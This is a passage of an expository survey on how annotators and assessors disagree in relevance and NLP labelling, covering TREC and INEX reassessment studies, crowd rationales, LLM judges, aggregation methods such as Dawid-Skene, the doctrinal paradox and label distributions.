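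Test collections have changed since then. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a TREC collection from 2019 that researchers still use heavily. (They list lower figures for the original experiment, an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890, possibly because Voorhees also tested a second collection.) The documents in the 2019 collection are short passages, which assessors grade on a four-point scale. Its 43 queries come from Bing's search logs and lack the written descriptions that told earlier assessors what the searcher wanted.

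Eight academics who work on search judged the passages again, with two of them assigned to each query. Their agreement with the original assessors, measured by kappa, was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades, and between 0.28 and 0.31 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant. Parry and colleagues summarise the four-grade agreement as an overlap of 0.15, but the figures behind that summary are identical to the kappas, so they are probably kappas entered in the wrong column.

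The missing descriptions seem to explain some of the disagreement. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone who wanted to know how a speech disorder might affect a sibling. Another rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types. Agreement on this query was close to chance. Even so, the average tau between rankings was 0.897, only slightly lower than in the older experiment.

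### Why the rankings hold

Many disagreements cancel out across queries. In an invented example, system A leads system B by 0.05, and replacing the assessor changes the gap on each query by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. If these changes follow a bell curve and are independent across queries, a new assessor would reverse the order on one query about 37% of the time. Over 50 queries, the standard deviation of the average change is only 0.15 / √50, or about 0.02, and the order would reverse about 1% of the time.

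Some disagreements also affect all systems similarly. In Parry and colleagues' experiment, the new assessors were generally stricter than the original ones, and most systems' scores fell. If every score falls by a similar amount, the systems' ranking stays the same.

The disputed documents also tend to be borderline cases. Parry and colleagues' assessors changed the grade of only 13% of the 800 passages that the original assessors had called non-relevant, and most of those moved up by a single grade. A one-grade change affects a system's score less than a change from the bottom of the scale to the top.

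### Crowd workers who had to quote their evidence

Two studies that collected reasons for judgements provide better evidence about which documents people dispute. In the first, *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge 700 web pages. Some workers gave only a judgement, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it.

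Requiring an excerpt improved the judgements even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. Agreement among workers on whether a page was relevant rose from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.79. The combined judgement of five workers matched the official TREC assessor on 92% of pages, up from 86%. Experienced workers took only slightly longer (29 seconds against 27). McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people already look for a reason when they judge a page, and that the task only makes them write it down. Workers may also have been more careful because a bad excerpt is easy to spot.

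Workers who quoted similar text were also more likely to be right. When McDonnell and colleagues dropped judgements whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's, agreement with the official assessor rose to 96%.

The second study, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), used the same method on a larger scale. It covered all 50 queries from a 2014 TREC test of web search, with about 100 pages per query and five workers per page, and collected 24,955 judgements with excerpts. Workers stayed on one query until they had finished its pages, because a trial on 370 pages had shown that this raised agreement with the official assessors from 67.3% to 78.1%. Kutlu and colleagues thought that workers who jumped between queries couldn't settle on a consistent threshold for relevance.

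The workers' majority judgement matched the official assessor's on 79.9% of pages, and a more elaborate way of combining their judgements did no better. Dropping judgements with dissimilar excerpts slightly lowered agreement this time, to 77.9%, so similar excerpts aren't a dependable sign of a correct judgement.

Although one page in five was in dispute, the crowd's judgements ranked the search systems almost as the official ones did. The official ranking used all 14,432 official judgements, whereas the crowd had judged only a sample of the pages, so Kutlu and colleagues made several comparisons:

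| Judgements used for the ranking | Compared with | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, on the sample | Official ranking | 0.937 |
| Official, on the sample | Official ranking | 0.905 |
| Crowd, on the sample | Official judgements on the sample | 0.947 |
| Official, with 20% changed at random | Official judgements on the sample | 0.882 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of whether it matters which pages people disagree about, because both involve about the same amount of disagreement with the same reference. The crowd's real disagreements swapped under 3% of pairs, while random disagreements swapped about 6%. So people seem to disagree mostly about pages that have little effect on the ranking.

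On more than half of the pages where most of the crowd workers disagreed with the official assessor, the workers split three to two. All five disagreed with the assessor on only 2% of the pages in the sample.

Crowd judgements produced a ranking closer to the official one than official judgements on the same sample did. Kutlu and colleagues don't take this to mean that the crowd judged better.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

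Kutlu and colleagues then examined 200 of the disputed pages. Two of the researchers judged each page before seeing anyone else's judgement, compared their views with the official assessor's and the crowd's, and agreed on a joint judgement. They sided with the assessor on 51.5% of the pages. On 21.5% they thought the assessor had made a mistake, and on another 20% they attributed their disagreement to a different idea of relevance. On the remaining 7%, the disagreement had other causes, such as an ambiguous query or a page that didn't load properly.

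Some of the judgements were clearly mistaken. One query asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, and the official assessor had accepted a page that was neither the website nor a link to it. Workers made a different mistake on the same query. One rated a page definitely relevant and quoted its description of the disease, apparently thinking the searcher wanted information about it. Without the quotation, the rating would have looked unusually generous rather than mistaken.

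The differences of opinion were mostly about how much relevant content was enough. For a query about the lyrics to the theme song of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, the official assessor rejected a page with only the first four lines, but the researchers would have accepted it. On a query about how to identify a Norway spruce, four workers quoted the same description of the tree. Two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant.

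Separating mistakes from differences of opinion required judgement. In 7% of the 200 cases, the official assessor had accepted a page that only linked to the answer or named a source for it, such as a page with a link to the lyrics of "Feliz Navidad". The written instructions said that such pages were not relevant. Kutlu and colleagues counted these cases as differences of opinion, but someone who held assessors to the instructions would count them as mistakes. That would raise the share of mistakes from 21.5% to 28.5% and lower the share of differences of opinion from 20% to 13%.

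All 200 pages were disputed, and the researchers chose them to cover different levels of disagreement, so the percentages don't apply to relevance judgements in general. When the researchers adjusted for how common each level was, they disagreed with the official assessor on about 47% of disputed pages, or roughly 9% of all pages in the sample. They did not check the undisputed pages, where the crowd and the official assessor could have made the same mistake.

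Even when all five workers disagreed with the official assessor about a page, the researchers sided with the assessor about 40% of the time. They also found mistakes in 37% of the individual crowd judgements on these pages, and admit that they may have made some themselves. Excerpts helped the researchers less when a worker had rejected a page, because a quotation can't show that something is missing.

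### What a stable ranking can hide

A stable ranking is weak evidence that the individual judgements are sound. In Kutlu and colleagues' data, 2,878 judgements (11.5%) came with an excerpt from a different page, which usually meant that the worker hadn't done the task. The crowd's ranking still had a tau of 0.937. These errors would have mattered much more to someone using the same data to decide whether a particular page answered a query, or to train a model on individual judgements.

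A leaderboard that tests models' reasoning by scoring their highlights also averages over many items, so its ranking could remain unchanged when annotators disagree, for the same reasons. A model's score on a single text would still depend on which annotator marked that text.

A model's overall score also depends on the assessor. Parry and colleagues ranked the passages by their new assessors' grades and scored that ranking against the original judgements, as if the assessors were a search system. The score, nDCG@10, is highest when the passages with the best grades take the top ten places, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The assessors' combined grades scored 0.81. The leading search systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, almost as high as people on this test.

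A system that scored 0.95 would match the original assessors better than other qualified people do. Parry and colleagues suspect that such a system would have learned one interpretation of the queries, and suggest that test collections may need an expiry date. The 0.81 limit is only rough, because it comes from eight assessors and 43 queries, and because people who knew what the original searchers wanted might have scored higher.

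### Close contests among the best systems

Averaging over queries protects large differences between systems better than small ones. If system A in the earlier example led by 0.01 instead of 0.05, a change of assessors would reverse the order about 32% of the time, even with 50 queries. When a new system beats the best existing one, the margin is usually small, so researchers often care about comparisons this close.

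An experiment at a 2006 workshop of INEX, an initiative on searching structured documents, showed how much this can matter. INEX assessors highlight the relevant passages of a document instead of judging it as a whole. In *Can we at least agree on something?*, Trotman, Pharo and Jenkinson had workshop participants assess 15 queries again, then compared how the two sets of judgements ranked the systems. Spearman's correlation, which like tau runs from −1 to 1, was 0.97 across all the systems. Among the 13 systems that were in the top ten under either set, it was −0.03, so the two sets put those systems in essentially unrelated orders.

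Differences of opinion were only one reason for the lower correlation. The participants had 80 minutes and a pool of about 135 documents per query, while the official assessors took nearly seven hours on average and had pools of about 500. Choosing only the top systems also lowers a correlation, because it removes the large differences between systems that show up in both sets of judgements.

The same pattern appears when an LLM judge replaces the human assessors. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examines 75 systems from a 2024 TREC test. Other researchers had found a tau of 0.89 between the rankings from human judgements and those from an LLM judge called UMBRELA, and concluded that the judge could replace people. Clarke and Dietz found that tau was about 0.85 among the top 60 systems but fell to 0.51 among the top 20,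 where the two rankings disagreed on almost a quarter of pairs of systems.

This is a good reason not to use the judge to decide which of two leading systems is better. It is weaker evidence that the judge is worse than a second human assessor, because the INEX experiment found an even steeper fall between two sets of human judgements. People also judged only 27 of the queries, so some of the differences among the top 20 may be noise. A fair comparison would need a second set of human judgements for the same queries and systems.

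### Biases that judges share

Averaging cancels out disagreements only if they point in different directions. Suppose system A is truly better than system B by 0.05, but a judge favours B by 0.06 on every query. A then appears to trail by 0.01, and adding more queries would make this wrong result look more certain. People can share a bias like this too, but the danger is greater with an LLM judge, because a single model usually makes all the judgements and the systems it evaluates may use similar models.

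One team in the TREC test exploited this deliberately. It had a language model grade the documents that several search systems found, and used those grades to produce the final ranking. The team's system came fifth when an LLM judged the results and 28th when people did.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists with both UMBRELA and human judgements. The reordering generally improved the results by human standards, so UMBRELA was good at finding relevant documents. But its scores no longer reliably showed which system was better. Tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings of the systems fell to 0.63 among the top 60 and 0.44 among the top 20. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on. Twelve systems scored above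 0.95 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgements.

The simulation is an extreme case, since every system used the same grades as the judge. Real systems would share only some of the judge's preferences. Clarke and Dietz expect the problem to grow as developers build LLM grading into their products, and they cite experiments in which LLM judges favoured LLM-based search systems.

### Finding the passage that makes a document relevant

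A model can correctly label a document relevant for the wrong reason. INEX is useful for testing this because its assessors marked the relevant text, which serves as a rationale for their judgement. Trotman and colleagues found that people agreed more about which documents were relevant than about which passages were. On one query, four assessors judged the same document relevant but marked no passage in common.

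Trotman and colleagues had three to five assessors for each query, and the amount of text that all of them marked as relevant shrank with each additional assessor. If the trend continued, eight assessors would have no relevant text in common, and 19 would have no relevant document in common. The researchers warn that both numbers go well beyond the data. Some of the disagreement came from marking habits, since about half of the assessors preferred passages of a standard size and the others varied the size.

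*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) compared models' highlights with human ones, using later INEX collections. These contain Wikipedia articles and 120 judged queries, and assessors had marked an article as relevant to a query in more than 10,000 cases. The models received six examples of human highlighting, then had to extract the relevant text from each article.

Saha and colleagues measured precision, the share of the model's text that the person had also marked, and recall, the share of the person's text that the model found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. GPT-4.1-mini scored an F1 between 0.64 and 0.67, depending on the examples and the collection. For a single document, an F1 of 0.65 equals an overlap of 0.48, just short of the 0.5 that counts as a match in ERASER. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, scored between 0.52 and 0.61.

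The models tended to mark too much. With one set of examples, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases from the 2009 collection. Marking more text raises recall but lowers precision, and a model that marked everything would have perfect recall. The models were also less precise when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or spread over several passages. With the same examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 on articles with one relevant passage and 0.50 on those with several.

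In a separate test, the models only had to say whether a document was relevant. Llama accepted 90% of the relevant articles from 2009, but also 70% of the non-relevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 61% of the relevant articles and 22% of those non-relevant ones. Llama's high score on relevant articles therefore came largely from accepting most articles, relevant or not.

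Saha and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't replace human assessors. Their results support this for the models they tested, which were small and already old by 2026, but provide little evidence about the strongest current ones. GPT-4o-mini is older than GPT-4.1-mini, and neither is a reasoning model, though Saha and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini the most advanced of the three models they tested and credit it with stronger reasoning. GPT-4o-mini accepted the fewest documents, but this can't show that models become stricter as they improve. It did better than the other two on a set of difficult articles, with a precision between 0.15 and 0.25. But Saha and colleagues had selected those articles because the other two models failed on them, which gave GPT-4o-mini an advantage.

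To interpret an F1 of 0.65, we need to know what F1 another careful human reader would get, and that score is missing. Saha and colleagues don't say how many people highlighted each article, and they note that little information exists about agreement in these collections. INEX normally relied on one assessor per query, preferably the person who wrote it. That person knows best what the query meant, but another careful reader might have marked different passages.

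## The view that there is one right answer and disagreement is error

When a search test has one assessor per query, that person's judgements count as correct for the purposes of the test. Some researchers make the stronger claim that most annotation tasks really have a correct answer. On this view, when two annotators disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the instructions were unclear.

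### The case for a single answer

Some judgements about reasoning are right or wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's solution to an olympiad problem. One step relied on the claim that every solution of a certain equation, apart from 1, has an absolute value below 1. In the simplest case the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, which also has the solution −2, so the claim is false. If two reviewers disagree about this step, the one who accepted it has missed an error, and it would be odd to keep both judgements as valid. Factual questions can be just as clear, as when an assessor accepted the wrong page as the Wilson's Disease Association's website.

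People make mistakes even on tasks they understand. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. The researchers mostly blamed errors on tiredness or shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it carefully. If a reference standard keeps these mistakes, a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

There is also the practical argument that if each research group chose whose answers to count, nobody could compare their models' scores. Several of the researchers interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed one label per item for later use.

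In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) had to choose between two filters for a company's chatbot. Eighty people each judged whether ten questions, drawn from a set of 50 on which the filters disagreed, called for a subjective or value-based answer. Their agreement was low (alpha 0.21). Kraus and Kroll think such disagreement is informative, but they still averaged the judgments and chose the stricter filter, because the chatbot needed a single filter.

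### Random mistakes and shared habits

If disagreement is error, the kind of error matters. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 items, each with a true label from a set of five, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a fallible annotator. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels.

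When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network learned to ignore them, even when kappa was very low. It scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones because it was often right where the annotator was wrong. Testing it only against the annotator's labels, as is usual, would therefore have underrated it.

When the annotator instead overused one label, the network learned this habit along with the real pattern. Because the test labels contained the same bias, its score could look better than its true performance. When the items' features predicted the labels very strongly, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With weaker relationships it happened at values between 0.67 and 0.8, which many researchers tolerate, and with the weakest it could happen even above 0.8.

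Reidsma and Carletta think real annotators make this kind of mistake. When a speaker says "Yeah", for example, one annotator may usually label it as agreement and another as just showing attention. They recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements as well as reporting a coefficient. One test is to take only the items on which two annotators disagree and check whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, that is a warning sign, but a small sample can hide such a relationship.

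This is a good argument against relying on a kappa threshold, but it doesn't show that patterned disagreement is always error. The simulation had true labels because Reidsma and Carletta created them. In real data, a bad habit and a considered opinion can both produce a pattern. Some LiveNLI annotators consistently preferred different kinds of explanation, and a test for randomness would flag their disagreement as patterned, though neither preference is obviously a mistake.

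### Tasks between objective and subjective

Kraus and Kroll argue that whether disagreement is error depends on the task. They use a scale from earlier work on content analysis, with three kinds of task:

- Manifest content is observable on the surface, such as the number of times the name "Susan" appears in a document. A different count is a mistake.
- Latent pattern content is something that guidelines can define well, though reasonable people will still disagree about some cases. An image may be truly ambiguous, for example.
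- Latent projective content requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist.

Kraus and Kroll would first reduce careless errors through training, practice rounds and short tasks. They would then remove disagreement about manifest content and keep it for the other two kinds of content. They reject the idea that every response to a subjective task is equally valid, because some annotators will always be inattentive.

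The label and the rationale for the same item can fall at different points on this scale. For example, the two annotators who called "I'm so sick of summer" false gave different reasons. The label was nearly objective, but choosing a reason involved more judgement. Evidence that a task has one right label is therefore not evidence that it has one right rationale.

### Fixing one belief in the guidelines

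The organisers of a subjective task can still set a single standard for annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the prescriptive paradigm. The organisers choose one belief about, say, what counts as hate speech, and write it into guidelines. Annotators apply the guidelines and set their own opinions aside. If they disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the organisers need to correct the problem.

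Under the descriptive paradigm, the organisers ask for annotators' own opinions and preserve the differences, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either paradigm better in general. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs the descriptive one, while a company that enforces a content policy needs the prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels then neither show the range of opinion in a usable way nor reflect one policy consistently.

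The prescriptive paradigm requires only that there is a right way to apply the chosen policy, which is weaker than the view that each item has a right answer.

Röttger and colleagues tested the two paradigms on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each annotator labelled every post as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

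| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but the short definition did not. The control group tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group, so its members were probably using their own opinions. This fits the finding that human rights lawyers agreed less when the task left out information they needed.

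But people can agree because they are all applying bad guidelines. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified violence on television and worked hard to get high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, though few viewers would have agreed with that.

The kappa of 0.78 also measures agreement on labels, and annotators could have chosen the same label by applying different parts of the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, information that most projects lose. These records would serve as a simple kind of rationale and let organisers see whether annotators who chose the same label had used the same guideline.

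### Combining the judgements that remain

Guidelines rarely remove all disagreement, so organisers who want one label per item have to combine the annotators' judgements. The simplest method is majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. With nine annotators, this rises to 98%. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, generalises this result. If independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

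Majority vote counts everyone equally, though some annotators are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often each person is wrong without knowing the right answers. Their application was medical records, and researchers now use the method widely for annotation. It works as follows:

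1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each annotator gives each label when a particular label is true. Also estimate how common each label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

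In an invented example, assessors A and B are right 60% of the time and C is right 90% of the time. Half of the documents are relevant, and the assessors' mistakes are independent. Over many documents, A and B each match the majority 76% of the time, and C matches it 82% of the time. C's lead is small because A and B can outvote C, but it is large enough for the method to use.

Suppose A and B call a document relevant and C disagrees. After the first round, the method gives A and B a probability of 0.69 of being right. Each further round lowers their estimated accuracy relative to C's, so this probability falls. It drops just below one half in the sixth round and eventually settles at 0.20, which is the correct figure given the assessors' real accuracy:

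- A and B right, C wrong: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036
- A and B wrong, C right: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144
- probability that A and B are right: 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20

The method also accounts for the kinds of mistake people make and how rare a label is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators chose a label that applies to only 20% of items, and the third, who was more accurate, chose the other label. The majority's label had a probability of 0.11. If both labels had been equally common, that probability would have been 0.34, so the more accurate annotator's label would still have been the more likely one. Biased annotators can also be useful, because the model corrects for consistent bias.

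Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to judgements of which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The model gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Low agreement therefore doesn't rule out a right answer that enough annotators can find.

This certainty depends on the model's assumptions that every item has exactly one true label and, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states, that judges' answers are independent of each other once that label is known. Suppose most annotators think a museum exhibit probably attracts thousands of visitors, and a minority consistently demand stronger evidence. The model will treat one group as prone to error because, unlike models that allow several true labels, it can't represent both as right.

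The independence assumption often fails as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers label 1,000 sentence pairs, and compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation, the majority of equally accurate but independent judges was right about 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and a similar alternative closed at most 11% of the gap between real and simulated panels across four datasets.

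Kohli's result is a strong reason not to treat LLM judges as independent. But some of the shared errors may not be errors, because a third of the items came from those that people disagreed about most. If 45 of the 100 people chose a label and all nine models chose it too, Kohli would have counted nine mistakes.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Another problem arises when annotators judge both a conclusion and the reasons for it, and better estimates of accuracy don't solve it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate this problem with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and they breached it.

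| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability and a majority rejects liability. The defendant loses if the court votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from them, but wins if it votes on the verdict alone. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), it arose in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a US Supreme Court case that depended on whether a confession was coerced and whether it had affected the outcome of the trial.

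List and Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They consider any rule that turns the individual judgements into a collective set, and ask for three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgements.
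- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the collective judgement on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also require the collective set to be as rational as the individual ones, meaning complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No rule can satisfy all these requirements.

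To see why, let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach" in the court example. Two judges accept P, two accept Q and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat these three propositions alike, because each has the same number of supporters. If the rule accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has rejected P. List and Pettit extend this argument to groups of any size.

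In AI evaluation, the premises could be the steps of a model's proof. Suppose three reviewers each find a fatal error in a different step of a three-step proof. Every step passes by two votes to one, but all three reviewers reject the proof. The merged record would describe an invalid proof with no invalid steps, so no consistent judge could match it in full. This makes it worse than the majority highlight in the three-word example, which nobody gave but someone could reasonably have given.

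It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, found little evidence on the question and studied it mathematically. Depending on how people's judgements are distributed, the paradox can be impossible, become very rare as a group grows, or remain common however large the group is. For example, if each person accepts each of two premises independently with probability 0.8, about 64% accept both, and a large group will almost never contradict itself. If the probability is 0.6, only 36% accept both, and a large group almost always will. Recruiting more annotators can therefore make the paradox more likely when the premises are closely contested.

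### Keeping a rationale in one piece

The theorem is compatible with there being one right answer. The three judges hold three different sets of views, so at most one of them is right about everything. Someone who believes in a single standard can accept the theorem and combine judgements differently.

One option is to adjudicate whole rationales. Annotators discuss their disagreements, or another person reviews them, and the team adopts one complete rationale that makes sense. In List and Pettit's terms, this usually gives up anonymity because one person's judgement gets special weight. The adjudicator may also be wrong, as Kutlu and colleagues admitted about their own review of disputed pages.

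Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe rules that choose a whole set of judgements without an adjudicator. A group can adopt the set that the most members submitted, or the consistent set with the smallest total distance from everyone's judgements. Both rules produce a three-way tie in the contract case, because all three judges submitted different sets and each set differs from each of the others on two questions. Many datasets have only three annotators per item, so they may often need someone to break such ties.

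Wang and colleagues automated a kind of adjudication for mathematical reasoning. Several language models independently list the errors in a solution, with the step, an explanation and supporting evidence for each. Another model then reads the solution and all the lists and writes a single verdict, or the models debate until they reach a consensus. A panel of three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points at identifying the steps that people had marked as faulty. A single GPT-5.4 also scored about ten points higher than the best of the Claude and Gemini models, so a panel wasn't the only way to improve. The test didn't check whether the panel's explanations of the errors were right, as they would need to be to serve as a reference rationale.

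Another option is to combine only the annotators' conclusions, not their rationales. This prevents the majority label from contradicting a merged rationale, but it leaves nothing to compare a model's reasons with, so the evaluation can measure only whether the model reaches the right conclusion.

Voting on the verdict can also be less accurate than voting on the premises. Suppose the three judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, independently, and both premises are true. Voting on the premises then gives the right verdict 61% of the time, and voting on the verdict does so 49% of the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the verdict is more accurate, at 89% compared with 83%. The better method therefore depends on the case, and on whether a false "liable" or a false "not liable" would do more harm.

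Voting on the premises, which gives up systematicity, also requires agreement about what the premises are. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. In a contract case, a legal test separates the premises from the conclusion, but free-text explanations usually come with no such test. The annotators who judged whether an author's hunches were realistic mentioned different considerations, so they had no common list of premises to vote on.

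### Where a single standard works

The view is most convincing when something besides opinion can settle a dispute. For example, a reviewer can check whether −2 solves an equation by substituting it, and an assessor can check who runs a website. A careful adjudicator can then determine which annotator was wrong and explain why.

Even in mathematics, the view that there is one right answer doesn't apply to every part of a rationale. A proof can differ from the expected one and still be valid, and reviewers may agree that a step is false but disagree about how much it matters. Wang and colleagues used models to rate errors from neutral to fatal but did not validate these ratings.

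For subjective tasks, stricter guidelines can make annotators agree, but someone has to choose which belief the guidelines encode. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be difficult and may exclude minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. They see an advantage in putting the belief in writing, since people can then examine and challenge it. People then argue about the guidelines instead of individual posts, though some disagreement about posts remains because even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

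The same is true of some tasks that seem neutral. Guidelines for the museum example could require annotators to call a statement true only if it is at least 90% likely. This would probably settle some disagreements about the number of visitors, but whoever chose the 90% threshold would also have chosen which annotators were right.

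## The view that a model should match the spread of human judgements

For the museum example, researchers could ask many people and record the share who choose each label, instead of setting a threshold. Researchers call these shares a label distribution. Suppose 60 out of 100 people think thousands of visitors most likely come to see the exhibit, and 40 think the text leaves this undecided. On this view, the 60/40 split is the reference standard, so a model does well if it predicts about 60/40 and badly if it is certain of either answer.

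### Splits that persist

If disagreement came only from carelessness, asking more people should reveal one answer with mistakes scattered around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using sentence pairs from five datasets. About 50 people rated each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

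For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which represents one true answer plus noise. The other could use several bell curves, which represent groups of people clustered around different answers. A second cluster that appeared only by chance shouldn't help predict the ten unseen ratings.

The second clusters generally helped. In 20% of the pairs, a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In one such pair, the ratings depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the result doesn't mean that every question divides people.

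Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed because they had too little context. They showed raters a pair of words, then the same words in sentences, then a whole paragraph. The variance in ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should spread ratings out at random, whereas the evidence for separate clusters was stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. This fits the later finding that images did not clearly reduce disagreement about captions.

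Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes items from two standard inference tests, SNLI and MNLI, but only those where three of the original five annotators had agreed. It also includes short stories for which people choose the better of two explanations.

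| First sentence | Statement to judge | Original five labels | New 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 true, 2 undecided | 50 true, 50 undecided |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 true, 2 undecided | 7 true, 93 undecided |
| A man sees someone cocking a pair of pistols | He saw him preparing to fire | 2 true, 3 undecided | 94 true, 5 undecided, 1 false |

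All three items looked equally contested with five annotators, but only the first divided a large group. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had chosen items with close votes, so these changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full test sets. The results still show that a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what most people think or of whether they are divided.

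Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation between annotators, as distinct from mistakes caused by lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers can't all hold. In one of her examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and the other person replies that they are just mad at their agent. The reply could reasonably count as a yes or a no. She accepts that a single label makes sense for questions such as what the capital of Italy is.

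Plank also points out that many papers introduce methods for training models on annotators' separate labels but then test those models against the majority label. Under that test, even a model that had learned the spread of labels perfectly would get no credit for it.

### How to compare two distributions

Entropy, Riedler and colleagues' measure of disagreement, has this formula:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

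Here p is the share of people who chose a label, and the sum runs over all labels. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1. Entropy describes a single distribution, so it can't show whether a model matches people. For example, a 60/40 split and a 40/60 split have the same entropy.

Total variation distance does compare two distributions. If p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability the model gave it, then:

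TVD = ½ × Σ |p − q|

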